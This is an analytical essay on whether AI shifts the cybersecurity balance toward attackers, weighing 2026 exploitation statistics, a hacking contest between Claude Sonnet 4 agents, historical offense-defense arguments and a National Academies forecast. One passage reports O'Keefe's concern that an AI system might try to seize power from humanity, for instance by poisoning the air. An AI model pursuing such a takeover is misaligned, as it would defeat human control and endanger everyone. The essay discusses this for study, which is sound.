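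Jason Healey and Tarang Jain propose a method that takes less work because it uses figures security companies already publish. Schneier describes it in Security Boulevard's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025). Healey and Jain sort the figures into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and look at trends instead of individual numbers. Using all three groups helps because the figures have different weaknesses. For example, more intensive searching raises the number of known vulnerabilities, but it shouldn't by itself raise victims' losses. If figures in all three groups worsened for several years, data collection would be a less likely explanation, though the cause might still be that more of the economy had moved online.

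### What happened to attacks in 2026

According to VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number added to VulnCheck's list of flaws known to be exploited rose by only 10 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If a shortage of publicly known flaws had been holding attackers back, such a large increase in disclosures should have led to noticeably more attacks.

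VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. VulnCheck compared this with a general rate of 1.4 percent and found no evidence in these data that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to be exploited than others.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the general rate divides all the flaws added to the list during the half-year, including old ones, by the number published in that time. The rate implies that about 35,000 were published. Judging by VulnCheck's figures on delays, attackers had used between 0.5 and 1 percent of those by the end of June, so AI-discovered flaws may have been exploited somewhat more often than other new flaws. But with only 14 cases, the difference could be due to chance, since the statistical range around 1.3 percent is about 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

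A higher rate wouldn't be surprising. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. This may be because models are good at finding such flaws or because people direct them to look for the most serious ones.

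Neither rate measures how much AI helps attackers. If criminals use AI to find a flaw and keep it secret, that flaw isn't among the 1,061. If a person finds a flaw and criminals then use AI agents to exploit it, as they may have done in the PaperCut campaign, the flaw counts as an ordinary one. The 1.3 percent figure mostly concerns what happens after researchers use AI to find a flaw and publish it.

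The 1,061 flaws are also about 3 percent of those published in the half-year, and equal to about a tenth of the increase from the previous six months. Either most of the increase had other causes, or many people who find flaws with AI don't say they used it.

### What newer figures add

Later reports describe faster attacks. Rapid7's third-quarter figures show that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, according to Townsend (2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year was 80 days.

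Attacks may have become faster between the two periods, but the choice of flaws can also make a large difference. VulnCheck includes flaws published years earlier. If only flaws attacked within 31 days are counted, the median time to attack falls from 80 days to zero, because about 61 percent of those flaws were attacked on or before the day of publication. A comparison over time is therefore useful only if the same company applies the same rules throughout.

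Townsend also reports that AI appeared in 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. This is probably too low, because investigators can't always tell whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's commands. If they recognize AI in one of every four cases where criminals used it, the true share is 32 percent. Even a correct figure wouldn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without AI.

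Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. VulnCheck sounds more reassuring, calling the impact so far "real but modest." Both could be right, since attackers can act faster without succeeding more often.

### Delayed and undetected attacks

The reassuring figures come from a short period. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April, and CyberScoop notes that Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, followed in May. Most of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list had been public for over a month before the first known attack, so most attacks on flaws published in June would come after VulnCheck stopped counting. VulnCheck says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure.

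In September, Martin still reported record patching without a comparable rise in attacks. That finding covers a longer period, but it too leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Extortionists have to contact their victims, but spies try to stay hidden for years, so if AI mainly helped spies, figures based on known attacks might hardly change at first.

The number of exploited flaws observers find also depends on where they look. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and during the half-year it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against these computers. The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities included only 12 of those 61.

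Better observation can also look like a rise in attacks. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws grew substantially from 2024, but VulnCheck links this to security companies starting to catalog many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. Attackers may have been exploiting similar flaws for years without anyone recording it.

### What a controlled contest can measure

An experiment avoids many of these problems because the organizers can see every attempt. Balassone and colleagues ran hacking matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and controlled more of the conditions than any count of real attacks does, but the result still depends on the definition of success.

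The defenders kept intruders out 72 percent of the time, but they met the paper's strictest standard, which also required patching a flaw and keeping every service running, only 15 percent of the time. Some of the teams that avoided an intrusion were probably safe only because the attacker never found a way in.

Under that strictest standard, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 4 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers' favor, so the experiment can't rule out a large advantage for attackers.

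Attacks also decided few of the matches. Twelve of the 23 were draws, and only three of the 11 victories came from capturing the hidden files that earned attackers points. In the other eight, the winner had lost fewer points for interrupting services on its own machine.

People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the attacking agents had trouble with a common tool for controlling a remote machine. Since the platform doesn't list each machine's flaws, Balassone and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an attack failed because of the defense or because the attacker missed a flaw.

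A longer version of the contest could come much closer to measuring the balance. The organizers could give the attacker 15 minutes, then 30, then an hour, while keeping the defender's time the same, and record how long the attacker needed to succeed in half its attempts. If the attacker needed 40 minutes with one generation of models and 60 with the next, the balance in this contest would have moved toward defense, even if both sides had become far more capable.

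### The argument that the balance rarely changes

Several centuries of history may matter more than short experiments and a few months of data. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance has stayed stable through technological revolutions, so the burden of proof is on people who expect AI to upset it.

Tabarrok gives three examples. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't overwhelmed the internet and defenders haven't eliminated hacking. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Armies have gone from swords to airstrikes since 1400, but the share of the world's population that dies in war each year shows almost no long-run trend, although it has varied greatly.

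His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the territory it conquers, and a hacker needs good security too. If everyone has to attack and defend, a technology that makes one easier may not give anyone a lasting advantage.

The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The theory predicts more wars when offense has the advantage, but longer ones when defense does, as in the First World War. Suppose ten quick wars kill 100,000 people each in one century, and two long wars kill 500,000 each in the next. The total is a million in both centuries, even though the balance has shifted from offense to defense.

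O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have controlled 100,000 years ago. This might reflect a long-term shift toward offense, but territory is also an imperfect measure, because better roads, tax collection and administration help large states hold together. The link between the balance and war is itself disputed. Fearon argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that the historical record supports the opposite of the conventional view of how military technology affects war.

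O'Keefe's stronger objection is that even a temporary advantage for offense can do permanent harm. A society destroyed by an invader gains nothing if defense recovers a century later. O'Keefe is mainly concerned with an AI system that tries to seize power from humanity, and adds that it might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it poisoned the air, for example, it would be unharmed because it doesn't breathe. Tabarrok's explanation is also weaker for a lone criminal than for a state, because the criminal has much less to defend.

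O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict in the data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several per century have done so since. A reader of the essay suggested instead that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but hardly affected the global death rate. Either way, an average with no trend can hide a growing risk of extreme events, which matters most for harms such as pandemics.

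### Whether defenders adjust in time

There is also an economic reason to expect stability. When attacks become cheaper, defenders buy more protection, because any protection that costs less than the damage it prevents is worth buying. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, and presidents now travel in armored cars and speak behind bulletproof glass. Forecasts that assume defenders won't respond therefore give an upper limit on the harm.

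Suppose a hospital has a 2 percent yearly chance of a breach that would cost $5 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A new hacking tool raises the chance to 40 percent and the expected loss to $2 million. The hospital can reduce the chance to 4 percent by spending $300,000 a year. Its total expected cost is then $500,000 a year, which is much less than $2 million but still five times what it was before the tool appeared.

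Counting only breaches would show a rise from 2 to 4 percent but miss most of the added cost, which is in the hospital's security budget. The balance can therefore shift toward offense while attack figures stay stable, so a good measure of outcomes has to include what people spend to keep those figures stable.

The argument also assumes that an affordable defense exists. If the cheapest effective protection cost $3 million a year, the hospital would be better off accepting the breaches. A rich company might find protection worthwhile at a price that a small hospital can't pay.

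The hospital's risk also depends on how quickly it adapts. It has a 64 percent chance of at least one breach while installing its new defenses if that takes two years, but about a 4 percent chance if it takes a month. If a much better hacking tool appears every year and each adjustment takes two years, the hospital never catches up, even though it responds sensibly every time.

Defenders adjust at very different speeds. Browser makers can send a fix to most users within days, while the organizations Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge may need years to modernize. Vaccine factories also take years to build. These slower defenders may have kept up with earlier technologies only because they had decades to adapt, so past stability is weak evidence that they will keep up with AI if it improves much faster. Slow adjustment is tolerable when the losses are recoverable, as with most card fraud,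 but not when a single successful attack could kill millions of people.

### A forecast without an accepted measure

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concludes that AI is likely to favor attackers in the near term and may favor defenders later. The National Academies are nonprofit institutions that advise the government.

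The near-term forecast rests on much the same reasoning as Chismon's: attackers' tasks are easier to speed up than those of defenders, who have to coordinate teams and change systems without breaking them.

The National Academies envision defense eventually becoming a continuous process instead of occasional checks. AI systems would look for flaws, patch them, verify code, detect intruders and respond to incidents, using the same constantly updated picture of the network. This would work better the more defenders can see of their own systems, and attackers would struggle to get an equally complete view. But this approach would require investment and coordination, and the AI systems would give attackers new targets. Restricting access to the best models might give defenders more time, though the National Academies doubt that such limits would last as the technology spreads.

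Paul England calls the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic" (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). He says the central task is to shorten the time between the two.

Measuring that interval would be difficult. The consultation was asked which metrics could track the advantage of attackers or defenders, and its assignment cited the "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity." It found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, or for tracking changes over time. It adds that generative models offer no clear guarantees about their behavior, so evaluators have to estimate probabilities.

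The National Academies also draw a lesson from the early internet. In the late 1990s, companies could easily demonstrate what a new product did, but its security was hard to quantify, so security often came second. Measuring risk became more central only after major incidents led to reporting requirements, regulation and cyber insurance. The lack of a good measure can affect the balance itself, because a company that can't show the value of better defenses has less reason to pay for them.

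Without an accepted metric, the forecast rests mainly on reasoning about how attackers and defenders work. The attack figures from 2026 don't clearly confirm it, but they don't refute it, since the consultation gives no end date for the near term. A better test would be to fix a defender's budget and track the cost of a successful attack. If the forecast is right, that cost should fall at first and later rise.
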